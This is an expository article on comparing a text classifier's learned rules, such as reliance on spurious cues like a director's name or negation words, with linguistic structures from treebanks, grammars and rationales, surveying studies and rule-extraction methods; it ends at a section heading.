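# Checking a text classifier's learned rules against linguistic structures recognised by experts

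## What the comparison is meant to find out

A text classifier is a model that assigns each text one of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. It can give the right labels by relying on an accidental regularity in its training texts while making little use of the language that indicates the correct label. One way to check for this is to recover the rules the classifier relies on and compare them with linguistic structures. A rule here is a condition on the text, or on the model's internal state, that predicts which label the classifier gives. Linguistic structures are patterns of form or meaning that experts describe independently of the classifier, such as which words a negation applies to or how a verb agrees with its subject.

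### Why accuracy does not settle it

A classifier learns from labelled examples. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, start from a very simple design. A program counts how often each word of a vocabulary occurs in a sentence, which gives a list of counts x, and the classifier computes

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\langle x, \theta \rangle}}$$

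where θ holds one weight per word and ⟨x, θ⟩ is the sum of the counts, each multiplied by its word's weight. An output above 0.5 means "positive". Training changes the weights so as to shrink the loss, a number that grows as the outputs move away from the correct labels. Neural networks put something far more complicated in place of the word counts, but they too adjust weights to shrink a loss, and a weight that reflects a coincidence can shrink it just as well as one that reflects meaning.

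Wang and Culotta fitted this classifier to sentences from film reviews and looked at the words with the largest weights. The positive words included *enjoyable* and *masterpiece*, but also *animated* and *spielberg*. Many of Steven Spielberg's films get good reviews, so his name tends to appear in positive sentences, although it does not itself express an opinion. Among the negative words, *seagal*, the name of an actor in martial-arts films, had a larger weight than *failure*. Both names are spurious cues, which are properties of a text that correlate with a label in the data at hand but do not bear on what the label means. A learned rule that relies on such a cue is called a shortcut.

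Developers normally test a classifier on held-out data, texts from the same collection that they set aside before training. Spielberg's name goes with praise in those texts too, so the shortcut also raises the test score. It fails later, when Spielberg makes a bad film and the classifier labels its reviews as positive. If two classifiers follow different rules and disagree on a share d of the held-out texts, their accuracies can differ by at most d, because on every other text they are both right or both wrong. Their scores will therefore be nearly equal if the collection contains few texts on which they disagree, however different their rules are.

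Clever Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited across Germany in the early twentieth century, tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. In 1904 a commission of thirteen people found no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed the conditions. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but 2 of 35 when he could not. He also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Pfungst concluded that Hans stopped tapping when he noticed small, involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face. More sums under the original conditions would not have shown this. Testing a classifier on held-out data from the same source has the same limitation, because the conditions stay the same.

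### Answering without the premise

The best-known case in language processing comes from natural language inference (NLI). The classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The hypothesis alone should not reveal the answer. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested whether it did. They trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses single words and pairs of adjacent words, on only the hypotheses from two large collections, SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI). Researchers call this test a hypothesis-only baseline.

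On SNLI the baseline got 67.0% right, where always choosing the most common label gets 34.3%. On MultiNLI's two test sets it got 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35%. Gururangan and colleagues trace this to the way the data came about: crowd workers read a premise, had to write one hypothesis for each label, and fell back on habits. To find the traces of these habits they computed, for each word and each label, the pointwise mutual information

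$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\, p(\text{label})}$$

which is zero when word and label are independent and grows as they occur together more often than chance would have it. *Nobody*, *no*, *never* and *nothing* pointed to contradiction, since the quickest way to contradict a caption is to negate it. Purpose clauses and words like *because* pointed to neutral: a worker who reads that dogs are running through a field adds that they run to catch a stick. Generic words such as *animal* and *outdoors* pointed to entailment. Even length helped, as half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words or punctuation marks were neutral.

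A classifier that sees both sentences may not rely on the same cues. To investigate this, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into an Easy part, which the baseline had labelled correctly, and a Hard part, which it had not. The strongest of three NLI models of the time scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the Easy part and 72.7% on the Hard part. The gap is consistent with reliance on the cues, though Hard items may also be difficult for other reasons. The Hard score is still far above chance, so the model must have used some information from the premise. Some cues also reflect valid inferences. As Gururangan and colleagues point out, a dog is an animal, and a classifier trained without such examples would miss a real kind of inference.

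### Whether current models still do it

Those models are long out of date, but the cues remain, and they are stronger in data that language models write. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received. They then trained BERT, a small pre-trained language model, on the hypotheses alone. It reached between 86% and 96% accuracy on the machine-written data, against 72% on SNLI. A far simpler classifier passed 60% using only ten well-chosen words. GPT-4 kept writing the same contradiction, using the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in its hypotheses.

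As for the models, the best evidence comes from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*. They deleted all nouns from NLI items and measured how much of its performance a system kept. With s for accuracy and c for the accuracy of guessing, the share a system retains is

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{without nouns}} - c}{s_{\text{intact}} - c}$$

RoBERTa, a small model trained further on MNLI, scored 87.8% on intact items. With every noun removed, it still labelled more than 72% of the pairs correctly, and so retained 72% of its margin over chance. Eight large language models were also tested, using prompts that restricted them to three answers so that they acted as text classifiers. On MNLI, every system that answered directly retained between 36% and 72% of its margin. On ANLI, whose writers were asked to fool strong models and so left fewer cues, the same systems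 retained only 14% to 29%.

Memorisation could also explain this, since MNLI is old and widely available online. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found evidence against this. The public training data of one model family contained 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round but 21% of those from MNLI, the reverse of what memorisation would require. They also built 368 new items from texts that postdate the models. When the nouns were removed, all eight language models retained more of their performance on items in MNLI's style than on items written to avoid its cues. The advantage reversed when the function words that carry the cues were removed instead.

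Two other results support the same conclusion. Entailed hypotheses tend to use verbs that are more common than those in their premises. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) compared items that follow this pattern with items that break it. LLaMA-3-8B scored 74.0 on the former and 61.7 on the latter, where 50 is chance. After further training on an inference dataset, the scores were 85.2 and 62.5, so nearly all of the gain was on items where the pattern gave the right answer. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), an automated search for shortcuts, removed suspected cues from MNLI items and measured how the predicted probabilities changed. BERT depended on nine of ten suspected features and RoBERTa on six. On sentiment data, the same procedure found no feature that the classifiers exploited, which suggests that models do not always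 use an available shortcut.

The question is still open for systems that reason step by step before they answer. The one such model in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's test, Grok 4.7, retained 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, almost no gap, but on only 400 items per task. A good score on part of the input also does not by itself show that a model used a shortcut. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave models the answer options of exam questions without the questions. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on grade-school science. Some of the models' written reasoning showed shallow tricks, such as choosing the "messiest" number. In other cases a model guessed the missing question and then answered it. On the science items where this led to the right answer, the guess matched the real question 83% of the time, though Balepur and colleagues concede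 that leaked test items may account for part of that.

### Three rules for a film review

A film-review classifier will serve as the example from here on. Suppose it labels reviews as positive or negative, does so with good accuracy, and an investigator has three candidates for a rule it might rely on:

- the *Spielberg* rule: the review contains "Spielberg", so it is positive;
- the *not* rule: the review contains "not", so it is negative;
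- the negation rule: a negation applies to a positive adjective, so the review is negative.

The sentences below are invented. "Yes" means that the rule's condition holds.

| Sentence | Correct label | Contains "Spielberg" | Contains "not" | Negation applies to a positive adjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielberg is on wonderful form. | positive | yes | no | no |
| The jokes are not funny. | negative | no | yes | yes |
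| There is not a dull minute. | positive | no | yes | no |
| The jokes are never funny. | negative | no | no | yes |
| Spielberg has not made a good film. | negative | yes | yes | yes |

The *not* rule and the negation rule agree on the unfunny jokes and on the bad Spielberg film. They differ on "not a dull minute", where "not" turns a complaint into praise, and on "never funny", which expresses negation without the word "not". Real reviews can mislead any rule about single words in similar ways. *CausalSent* (2025) compares a reviewer who "loved" a film with another who mentions the girl a character loves and calls the actor awful.

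In an invented example, each of the two rules acts as a complete classifier that labels a review negative where its condition holds and positive everywhere else. The rules agree on 980 of 1,000 held-out reviews. Of the remaining 20, the negation rule classifies 17 correctly and the *not* rule 3, so their accuracies differ by 14 reviews in 1,000, or 1.4 percentage points. Someone who knows only that a classifier scored 80% cannot tell which of the two rules it follows.

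### Linguistic, and relevant

Whether experts can state a rule in linguistic terms is a separate question from whether the rule bears on the label. Experts may recognise a rule that is irrelevant to the label, or fail to recognise one that is relevant, so their recognition alone can't show whether a rule is good or a shortcut.

In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to rewrite restaurant and shop reviews in a formal or casual register, and arranged the training data so that formal wording went with high ratings. BERT, trained on this data to predict one of five ratings, scored 60.8% on test reviews with the same arrangement and 41.5% when they reversed it. Register is a legitimate linguistic category, but it has no bearing on whether the food was good. When they inserted the single word "honestly" instead, the score fell from 63.4% to 36.4%.

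Grammar can mislead a model in the same way. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) found that language models associate sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, participle, with subject areas. The association was so strong that one model answered "France" both to a question about where Paris is located and to the nonsense "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence. On a sentiment task, OLMo-2-7B got 85% right when the prompt kept the sentence pattern associated with the task but replaced some words with synonyms, and 48% when the prompt used a pattern from another task. A grammarian could describe such a pattern exactly, even though it has nothing to do with sentiment.

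A rule can also be relevant without corresponding to a linguistic structure. For example, a classifier might learn that reviews ending in "9/10" are positive. No grammar describes the score as a structure, but it directly indicates the reviewer's opinion.

| | Bears on the label | Does not bear on the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts can state it in linguistic terms** | A negation applies to a positive adjective, so the review is negative | The wording is formal, so the rating is high (Zhou and colleagues); the sentence has a certain sequence of parts of speech, so it belongs to a certain subject (Shaib and colleagues) |
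| **Experts recognise no linguistic structure in it** | The review ends in "9/10", so it is positive (invented) | The review contains "Spielberg", so it is positive (Wang and Culotta) |

The *not* rule fits the table badly. Negation words are a linguistic category, so the rule belongs in the upper row, but *not* affects the verdict only through whatever it applies to. Wang and Culotta call a word's link to a label genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in choosing the label. Their two annotators agreed on 96% of words under that definition. *Not* would be a harder case than *Spielberg* or *wonderful*, and researchers dispute what makes a cue spurious.

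### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Anyone who extracts a rule from a classifier is offering an explanation of it, and explanations can succeed or fail in three ways that are easy to confuse. Fidelity is the share of texts on which the extracted rule set g gives the same label as the classifier f:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{number of texts } x \text{ with } g(x) = f(x)}{\text{number of texts}}$$

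Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what determines the classifier's output. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, whether or not it is faithful.

A proposed rule can have high fidelity and seem plausible but still be unfaithful, as the invented numbers above illustrate. Suppose the classifier follows the *not* rule and the investigator proposes the negation rule. The two agree on 980 of 1,000 reviews, so the proposal has a fidelity of 98%, and a linguist would find it highly plausible. But it is unfaithful because replacing "not funny" with "never funny" switches the classifier's output to "positive", whereas under the negation rule the output would stay the same.

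One calculation can measure fidelity, and a panel of readers can judge plausibility, but faithfulness is harder to test. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks on the reasoning their models wrote out. In one, GPT-5 predicted a model's answer from its reasoning more than 90% of the time. They still treated the reasoning only as soft evidence.

### The order of the comparison

The comparison itself proceeds in seven steps, here with the film-review classifier as the case.

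1. Choose the expert reference, the recorded expert knowledge against which to hold the classifier's rules. It might be a treebank, a collection of sentences in which experts have marked the grammatical structure, with added notes on which words each negation covers. Choosing it first keeps the investigator from picking whichever structure happens to suit the rules.
2. Extract candidate rules from the classifier.
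3. Confirm that the classifier uses them. For the *Spielberg* rule this means a counterfactual edit: take the name out of a review, leave everything else as it was, and see whether the output changes.
4. Score the match between each rule and the linguistic structure, by counting the reviews in which the rule's condition and the experts' annotation coincide and those in which only one of them is present.
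5. Ask linguists to judge the rules directly, since no reference records everything they know.
6. Test the classifier on sentences that separate the structure from the cue, such as "not a dull minute" and "never funny".
7. Interpret the result, with both questions of the four-cell table in view.

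## Choosing the expert reference

An expert reference should help an investigator decide whether a rule corresponds to a linguistic structure and whether that structure is relevant to the label. Most kinds of expert knowledge help with only one of these questions, so for many tasks the investigator will need two references. Grammars and treebanks describe structure, but they contain nothing about whether a film review is positive or negative. Rationales, the words a person marks in a text as the reason for its label, are relevant to the label but show little of how the words fit together.

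### What the references contain

A reference grammar is a book-length description of one language's patterns, with examples and known exceptions. A grammar of Spanish might include the rule that adjectives usually follow the noun but ordinals precede it, as in *las primeras horas* ("the first hours"). This detail makes a grammar a good reference for rules with conditions. But grammars are written in prose, so someone has to turn "usually" into a condition that a program can check. "Every adjective that is not an ordinal follows its noun" would be too general, since Spanish also has *una gran variedad* ("a great variety"), an example from *AUTOLEX* (Chaudhary, Sheikh and colleagues, 2022).

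Typological databases tabulate coarser facts about many languages. The best known is the World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS), where each entry has a language, a numbered feature and a value from a fixed list. Feature 83A, for example, is the order of object and verb, which can be object-verb, verb-object or no dominant order. English has the value verb-object. Missing values are a bigger problem in WALS than errors. In *Classifying Syntactic Regularities for Hundreds of Languages*, Coke, King and Radev (2016) counted almost 200 features and over 2,500 languages, but the average feature had a value for only about 400 of them. They also cite an estimate, based on the entries for Latvian, that about 96% of the values are right.

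WALS is of almost no use for the film-review classifier. All the reviews are in English, so every WALS feature has the same value for all of them and cannot separate positive reviews from negative ones. The database becomes useful when the labels relate to languages, for example when a classifier guesses a writer's first language from an English essay. Even then, it gives only the general pattern. Chaudhary and colleagues point out that WALS does not cover the cases in which an English object comes before its verb, as in "Which film did she like?"

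Treebanks describe individual sentences, word by word. The website of SUD, an annotation scheme discussed below, has a sample entry for "I'm happy about this". The line for the third word includes `3 happy happy ADJ JJ Degree=Pos 2 comp:pred`. From left to right, these are the word's position, the word itself, its dictionary form, two codes for "adjective", its degree, the position of the word it attaches to (*'m*) and the type of link. "Pos" means that the form is *happy* rather than *happier*, not that the opinion is positive.

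An investigator can use a treebank to check a structural condition on every sentence and count how often it holds. The largest collection, Universal Dependencies (UD), had 319 treebanks in 179 languages by June 2026, according to *Meet UD_Czech-PDTC* (2026). A treebank cannot show whether a structure matters for the label. If the treebank contains no film reviews, the investigator also has to run an automatic parser on the reviews and have an expert correct a sample.

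Experts can also write down rules and word lists for the task itself. Two invented examples are the list entry "funny, adjective, positive" and the rule "a negation word up to three words before a positive adjective reverses it". The rule handles "not made a good film" correctly, but it wrongly reverses "funny" in "not only funny but moving" and misses the negation in "I did not find the jokes in the second half funny". In such lists and rules, unlike in a treebank, experts state which label a word or phrase supports. Wang and Culotta's annotators, described in the previous section, produced something similar when they sorted words into genuine and spurious ones. But experts only write down what occurs to them, so a word's absence from the list is poor evidence that it is irrelevant. If they compiled the list by looking at which words go with which labels in old reviews, it may also contain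 spurious words such as *Spielberg*.

A rationale entry consists of a text, a label and the marked words, for example "The jokes are not funny", negative, "not funny". Rationales are good for testing whether a classifier relies on words that people consider relevant, but much less useful for testing how it combines those words. Both the *not* rule and the negation rule depend on the word "not" in this sentence, so the marking doesn't distinguish them.

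### Why the reference comes before the rules

Suppose that a classifier's rule has nothing to do with grammar, and that any given linguistic structure has a 5% chance of matching it well by accident. An investigator who named one structure in advance runs a 5% risk of a false match. One who looks at the rule first and then tries 20 structures runs a risk of

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

if the accidents are independent. Languages have far more than 20 structures to try, and an investigator may run through many of them in her head without counting them as attempts.

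Experts face the same temptation, because it is easy to think of a justification for a rule after seeing it. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore first asked language experts for their own account, for example of when Greek subjects follow the verb, and then showed them the extracted rules.

It helps to write down in advance the name of the structure, the annotation scheme, the texts, and the label that the structure ought to favour. If the rules resemble a structure that was not listed, the investigator can still pursue it, but as a new hypothesis to test on new texts.

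### Three ways of judging a learned grammar

Researchers who build programs that learn grammar from plain text have faced the same choice of reference. Van Zaanen's *Bootstrapping Structure into Language* distinguishes three ways to judge what such a program has learned.

One way to evaluate learned structures is to inspect the output and judge whether they are sensible, which is called the "looks-good-to-me" approach. It needs no annotated data, and the investigator can concentrate on whichever construction interests her. But it needs an expert, who can show the correct structures and leave out the others. The choice of input sentences can also favour a system unintentionally. And if two systems each find some correct and some incorrect structures, inspection gives no good way to rank them.

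In *Unsupervised Grammar Induction in a Framework of Information Compression by Multiple Alignment*, Wolff defends inspection by arguing that the human brain is by far the best learning system there is. He argues that for realistic language, there is no alternative to human judgement about which grammar is correct. That seems right, since treebanks are also made of human judgements. But the annotators of a treebank judged every sentence, and did so before the program produced anything.

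Another way to test the program is to generate sentences from a known artificial grammar and see whether the program recovers that grammar. This removes the need for an expert's opinion, but the result depends heavily on which grammar the investigator picked, and a simple one can make a system look better than it is. Nobody fully knows the grammar behind real language, so success on the artificial one may not carry over. Wolff adds that many grammars are compatible with any one sample of sentences, so a program can miss the target grammar and still find one that fits the sample.

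For text classifiers, the equivalent is to plant a rule in the training data, much as Zhou and colleagues did when they made formal wording go with high ratings. If an extraction method can't find a planted rule that the classifier demonstrably follows, we have little reason to trust the method elsewhere. But this tests only the extraction method, and the classifier trained on real reviews may have learned something else.

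Van Zaanen prefers the remaining option, which is to take the plain sentences from a treebank, let the program assign structures to them, and compare these with the experts' structures. He considers this the most objective of the three because it gives credit for partial success and allows systems to be ranked. However, it requires a treebank, which many languages lacked when he wrote, and the score depends on the annotation scheme. In his example, "Oscar sees Big Bird", the treebank brackets four units: the sentence, "Oscar", "sees Big Bird" and "Big Bird". If a program finds all four but also brackets "Big" as an adjective phrase, only 80% of its units count as correct, even though the extra bracket would have been right under a different scheme.

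The length of the sentences in the reference also affects the score. Van Zaanen's baseline, which gave each sentence a randomly chosen branching structure, scored 31% on an English treebank of questions about air travel and 52% on a Dutch one about public transport. The English sentences averaged 7.5 words and the Dutch ones 3.5, and a random structure is more likely to match in a short sentence because there are fewer possible structures. A match of 50% would therefore be well above chance on the English treebank but no better than chance on the Dutch one.

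### One sentence in two schemes

Universal Dependencies (UD) and Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) both represent a sentence as a tree in which every word except the root attaches to another word, its head. They differ substantially in how they treat function words such as prepositions and auxiliary verbs.

In UD, content words are the heads. Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues (2020) explain in *Universal Dependencies v2* that this makes it easier to see which grammatical relations languages share. Where English uses a preposition, another language may use a case ending, and linking the verb directly to the noun makes the two trees look alike. They acknowledge that the status of function words is controversial.

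*SUD or Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies* (Gerdes, Guillaume and colleagues, 2018) uses a different criterion, by which the head of a phrase is the word that determines where the phrase can occur. "Mary slept" is a sentence but "To Mary slept" is not, and "The boy talked to Mary" is a sentence but "The boy talked Mary" is not. Since "Mary" and "to Mary" occur in different places, "Mary" cannot be the head of "to Mary", and SUD makes "to" the head. By the same reasoning, auxiliaries and forms of "be" are heads. SUD still makes the noun the head of "the boy", although "boy" and "the boy" also occur in different places and some linguists therefore make "the" the head.

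Here is "The jokes are not funny" under both schemes.

| Word | Head in UD | Relation in UD | Head in SUD | Relation in SUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | jokes | determiner | jokes | determiner |
| jokes | funny | subject | are | subject |
| are | funny | copula | (root) | root |
| not | funny | adverbial modifier | are | modifier |
| funny | (root) | root | are | predicate complement |

Each tree has four links. If direction is ignored, the trees share only two of them, *the–jokes* and *are–funny*. A method that recovered the SUD tree perfectly would therefore find half of the links in the UD tree.

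The choice also affects the negation rule. Suppose the investigator takes "a negation applies to a positive adjective" to mean that a negation word attaches to the adjective. For this sentence, the condition holds in UD, where "not" attaches to "funny", but fails in SUD, where "not" attaches to "are". For "Spielberg has not made a good film", it fails in both schemes, because "not" attaches to "made" in UD and to "has" in SUD. Neither scheme directly marks which words a negation covers, so the reference needs a separate annotation layer for that.

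Two studies of language models found that the choice of scheme can change the conclusion. In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) trained probes on BERT and an older model, ELMo, in 13 languages. Probes are small add-on models that predict a sentence's tree from a language model's internal states. With BERT's layers combined, the probes attached about 4 percentage points more words correctly for UD than for SUD. Basque, Turkish and to a lesser extent Finnish went against the trend. Ordinary parsers did about equally well on the two schemes (89.9% and 89.6%), so SUD trees are not simply harder to learn.

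In *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax*, Jian and Reddy (2022) got the opposite result for English. Instead of training a probe, they built trees directly from BERT's attention weights, which govern how much each word's representation draws on the other words. The trees contained 46.4% of the links in the UD annotation and 59.0% of those in the SUD annotation of the same 1,000 sentences. One reason is that the method tended to link a verb like "told" to the following "that", which is correct in SUD but an error in UD. Jian and Reddy suggest that the two methods may recover different kinds of linguistic information.

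Neither study examined a text classifier, but anyone who extracts structure from a classifier's internal states will face the same ambiguity. Kulmizev and colleagues warn against mistaking the theory behind an annotation scheme for scientific fact. Programs can convert UD into SUD and back with little loss, so reporting the match against both takes almost no extra work and can show whether a conclusion partly reflects the choice of scheme.

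### Whose rationales

A reference built from rationales depends on who marked them. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) measured this dependence. They recruited crowd workers in six groups, combining two age bands (below 36 and above 37) with three ethnicities (Black, Latino and White). Each person chose a label and marked the words that supported it. After exclusions, they had 7,458 annotations from 744 people, covering two sentiment datasets and one of common-sense questions.

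People who choose different labels naturally mark different words, so Jakobsen and colleagues compared rationales only on items where all six groups had chosen the same label. This left 209 of 480 items in one sentiment collection, 152 of 263 in the other and 161 of 500 common-sense questions. The groups' rationales still differed. Young Black annotators' rationales overlapped least with the other groups' on the sentiment data, while White annotators' rationales were on average the most similar to everyone else's.

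Overlap was lowest on the common-sense questions. One of them asks where you would find people standing in a line outside, and the answer is a bus depot. As Jakobsen and colleagues note, one person might justify this by "people standing" and another by "a line outside", and both would be right even though their rationales share no words.

They then compared the annotators' markings with the words that two automatic explanation methods identified as most important to 16 classifiers. With one method, the overlap averaged 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gap between a classifier's best-matching and worst-matching annotator groups averaged 0.054. Choosing other annotators could therefore shift the result by almost a fifth. On the sentiment data, the classifiers generally matched older annotators better than younger ones. A classifier that predicted a group's labels well did not necessarily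 match that group's markings.

The group differences need some caution because each item had only one annotator per group. A difference on a single item may just be a difference between two individuals, and only the averages are evidence about groups. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) addresses the same problem in hate-speech detection, and its central measure is the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. It argues that fair predictions and fair explanations only partly coincide.

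Jakobsen and colleagues used only crowd workers as annotators, so their results don't show whether linguists would agree more with one another, or how much linguists would differ from lay readers. I expect the two groups would be answering somewhat different questions.

A lay reader marks the words that persuaded her, whereas a linguist may mark every word in the structure. It is sensible to have both mark the same small sample and to keep the two sets of markings separate. The investigator should also report how much the annotators' markings overlap, because an overlap of 0.29 between classifier and annotator is close to human agreement if two people reach 0.35, but far below it if they reach 0.80.

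### Which reference for which task

The table pairs some common classification tasks with a main reference and with a second one to cover what the first leaves out.

| Task | Main reference | Second reference |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | Treebank with notes on what each negation covers | Rationales or a list of opinion words, to establish relevance |
| Natural language inference | Expert-written rules about negation, quantifiers and word meaning (a dog is an animal) | Treebank, to check who did what to whom |
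| Grammatical or ungrammatical sentence | Reference grammar | Treebank with number and person marked, for agreement |
| Writer's first language | Research on second-language learners | WALS, for contrasts between the first language and English |
| Hate speech | Rationales from several groups of readers, kept separate | Expert word list that includes harmless uses of the listed words |

Before extracting any rules from the film-review classifier, the investigator might write: "In UD-annotated reviews with negation notes, a negation that covers a positive adjective favours the label 'negative', whichever negation word the reviewer uses." This wording separates the negation rule from the *not* rule.

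## Extracting rules from the classifier

Once the reference is fixed, the investigator needs rules to compare with it. The investigator can train a classifier made of readable rules, fit rules to the labels an existing classifier gives, or build rules from the classifier's internal activations, the numbers it computes between reading a text and choosing a label. These methods produce very different kinds of conditions, and a linguist can misread any of them.

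Two invented sentences show the difficulty:

- The film is funny, not sad.
- The film is sad, not funny.

"The film was funny, not sad" and "The film was sad, not funny" contain the same six words, but the negation applies to "funny" only in the second. A method that records only which words occur has to treat the two sentences alike, so it cannot express a rule that depends on which word is negated, however well its rules reproduce the classifier's labels.

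### A classifier made of rules

Yadav, Jiao and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Interpretable Text Classification against Spurious Correlations Using AND-rules with Negation*, used a Tsetlin machine, a classifier that learns a long list of AND-rules. Its input is the whole vocabulary, with a 1 for every word that occurs in the review and a 0 for every word that does not. Each rule, or clause, has the form

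$$C = \Big(\bigwedge_{k \in I} x_k\Big) \wedge \Big(\bigwedge_{k \in \bar{I}} \neg x_k\Big)$$

where x_k is true if word k occurs, I is the set of words that must occur and Ī is the set of words that must not. Half of a label's clauses vote for the label when they hold and the other half vote against it. The label with the best balance of votes wins. In the experiments each label had 3,000 clauses.

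For every clause and every word, training adjusts two counters. One determines whether the clause includes the condition "the word occurs", and the other whether it includes "the word does not occur". A setting s controls how readily clauses take up conditions. When a clause holds for a text of its own label, the conditions that are true of the text move towards inclusion with probability (s − 1)/s. When the clause wrongly fails to hold, its conditions move towards exclusion with probability 1/s. At s = 20 these probabilities are 95% and 5%, so clauses collect many conditions. At s = 2 both are 50%, and the conditions that survive are mainly those that are true of nearly every text. Most of these are "the word does not occur" conditions, because any one review leaves out most of the vocabulary.

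Yadav and colleagues give the example of a negative review whose writer was glad to see the ending credits. With a high s, a clause trained on it required the presence of *boring*, *ending* and *credits* and the absence of *friendly*, *good* and *like*. With a low s, it required only the absences. A low s also made the classifier more robust. After training on 1,707 film reviews, it was tested on 488 reviews that crowd workers had rewritten to reverse the verdict. It labelled 72.1% of them correctly at s = 2 but only 54.3% at s = 50. BERT labelled 82.2% correctly.

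Yadav and colleagues considered 20 of the 50 highest-scoring words for the negative label spurious at s = 20, and 11 at s = 2. Some spurious words still scored very high at s = 2, where *romantic* was the top positive word and *horror* was second on the negative list. Both name genres, so they are much like *Spielberg*. A readable classifier can still learn shortcuts, but an investigator will find them more easily.

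The word "negation" in the paper's title means logical negation. The condition ¬funny is true when "funny" does not occur in the review, so it is false for "The jokes are not funny", which contains the word. A clause could require both *not* and *funny*, but it would also hold for "The film is funny, not sad".

The rules here are the classifier itself, so fidelity is not a problem, but they are hard to read. Two labels with 3,000 clauses each give 6,000 to read, and a ranked list of word scores leaves out how the words combine. The experiments also extended the input using GloVe, a collection of word vectors in which similar words lie close together, so a condition may hold for a word that the reviewer never wrote. A Tsetlin machine trained on the same reviews also does not show what some other classifier has learned.

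### Mining the predictions

An investigator can study an existing classifier by looking for rules that reproduce its predictions. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019), a workshop report, describes an early version of this method by Sushil and colleagues. They identified the input features most important to a trained model's predictions, classed each as positively linked, negatively linked or not linked to a label, and learned the if-then-else rules that best explained the predictions.

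*DISCO* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2024) mines sequences of words instead of single features. The program takes the trained classifier and its training texts and works in three stages.

1. It collects the sequences that occur often enough. For SST-2, a collection of single sentences from film reviews, the settings were 2 to 10 words and at least 100 texts.
2. It keeps the sequences that tend to go with one of the classifier's predicted labels. The measure is a normalised form of the pointwise mutual information that Gururangan and colleagues used:

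$$\mathrm{NPMI}(s, y) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(y \mid s)}{P(y)}}{-\log P(s, y)}$$

3. It places each remaining sequence in neutral contexts, which are pieces of training text for which the classifier finds both labels about equally likely. If the average prediction for the label is above 0.7, the sequence becomes a rule.

NPMI runs from −1 (sequence and label never occur together) through 0 (independence) to 1 (they only occur together). Suppose "this book" occurs in 50 of 1,000 texts, the classifier labels 45 of those 50 positive, and it labels half of all texts positive. The NPMI is then log(0.9/0.5) divided by −log(0.045), or about 0.19. The value is low for such a strong tendency because most of the positive texts do not contain "this book". Even if all 50 were positive, it would only be 0.23. An investigator who sets the threshold without considering how often sequences occur can easily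 discard good candidates.

The "this book" example comes from Zhang and colleagues, who imagine training data in which every book review is positive and every film review is negative. The program would add neutral continuations to "this book", such as "is on the table". If the classifier still labels most of these sentences positive, "this book" is enough to produce that label, and the classifier may well give it to a review that calls the book badly written.

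For a BERT classifier trained on full-length film reviews, 350 sequences were frequent enough, 228 of those also passed the NPMI filter, and 154 became rules. On SST-2 the numbers were 125, 67 and 17, so the neutral contexts eliminated three quarters of the correlated sequences. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, they eliminated only 3 of 130. Some of the rules have nothing to do with the task. BERT tended to label a film review negative if it contained "because he's", and an SST-2 sentence positive if it contained "in its".

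One rule that DISCO found is nearly the *not* rule from the running example. An LSTM, an older kind of neural network, labelled SST-2 sentences negative if they contained "n't". The neutral context that Zhang and colleagues show for this rule begins "but n't most part he makes sure", a jumble of words in which "n't" negates nothing. The test shows that the classifier responds to the form "n't", but not whether its label also depends on what "n't" applies to in an ordinary sentence. Four machine-learning developers judged whether this classifier's rules were wrong reasons for a label, and they agreed no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low agreement mainly to very short rules such as this one.

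Unlike a list of words, a sequence preserves order, so DISCO could separate "not funny" from "not sad". The theory also allows gaps between words, but all the experiments used consecutive words. A rule would need a gap to link "not" with "funny" in "I did not find the jokes in the second half funny". The frequency threshold also excludes rare phrases from the candidates. DISCO did recover frequent cues that Zhang and colleagues had planted to test it.

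A rule's conditions can also be concepts instead of words. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) extracts such rules from language models that judge whether a text is harmful. The rules have the form "IF u DESPITE v", as in this invented example: "harmful, IF the text explains how to pick a lock DESPITE an educational purpose". For one of the models, fidelity on five datasets ranged from 0.71 to 0.98. These rules are pleasant to read, but to apply this one, a person or program must first decide whether the text has an "educational purpose", and mistakes at that step can make a rule look better or worse than it is.

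### Thresholds on neurons

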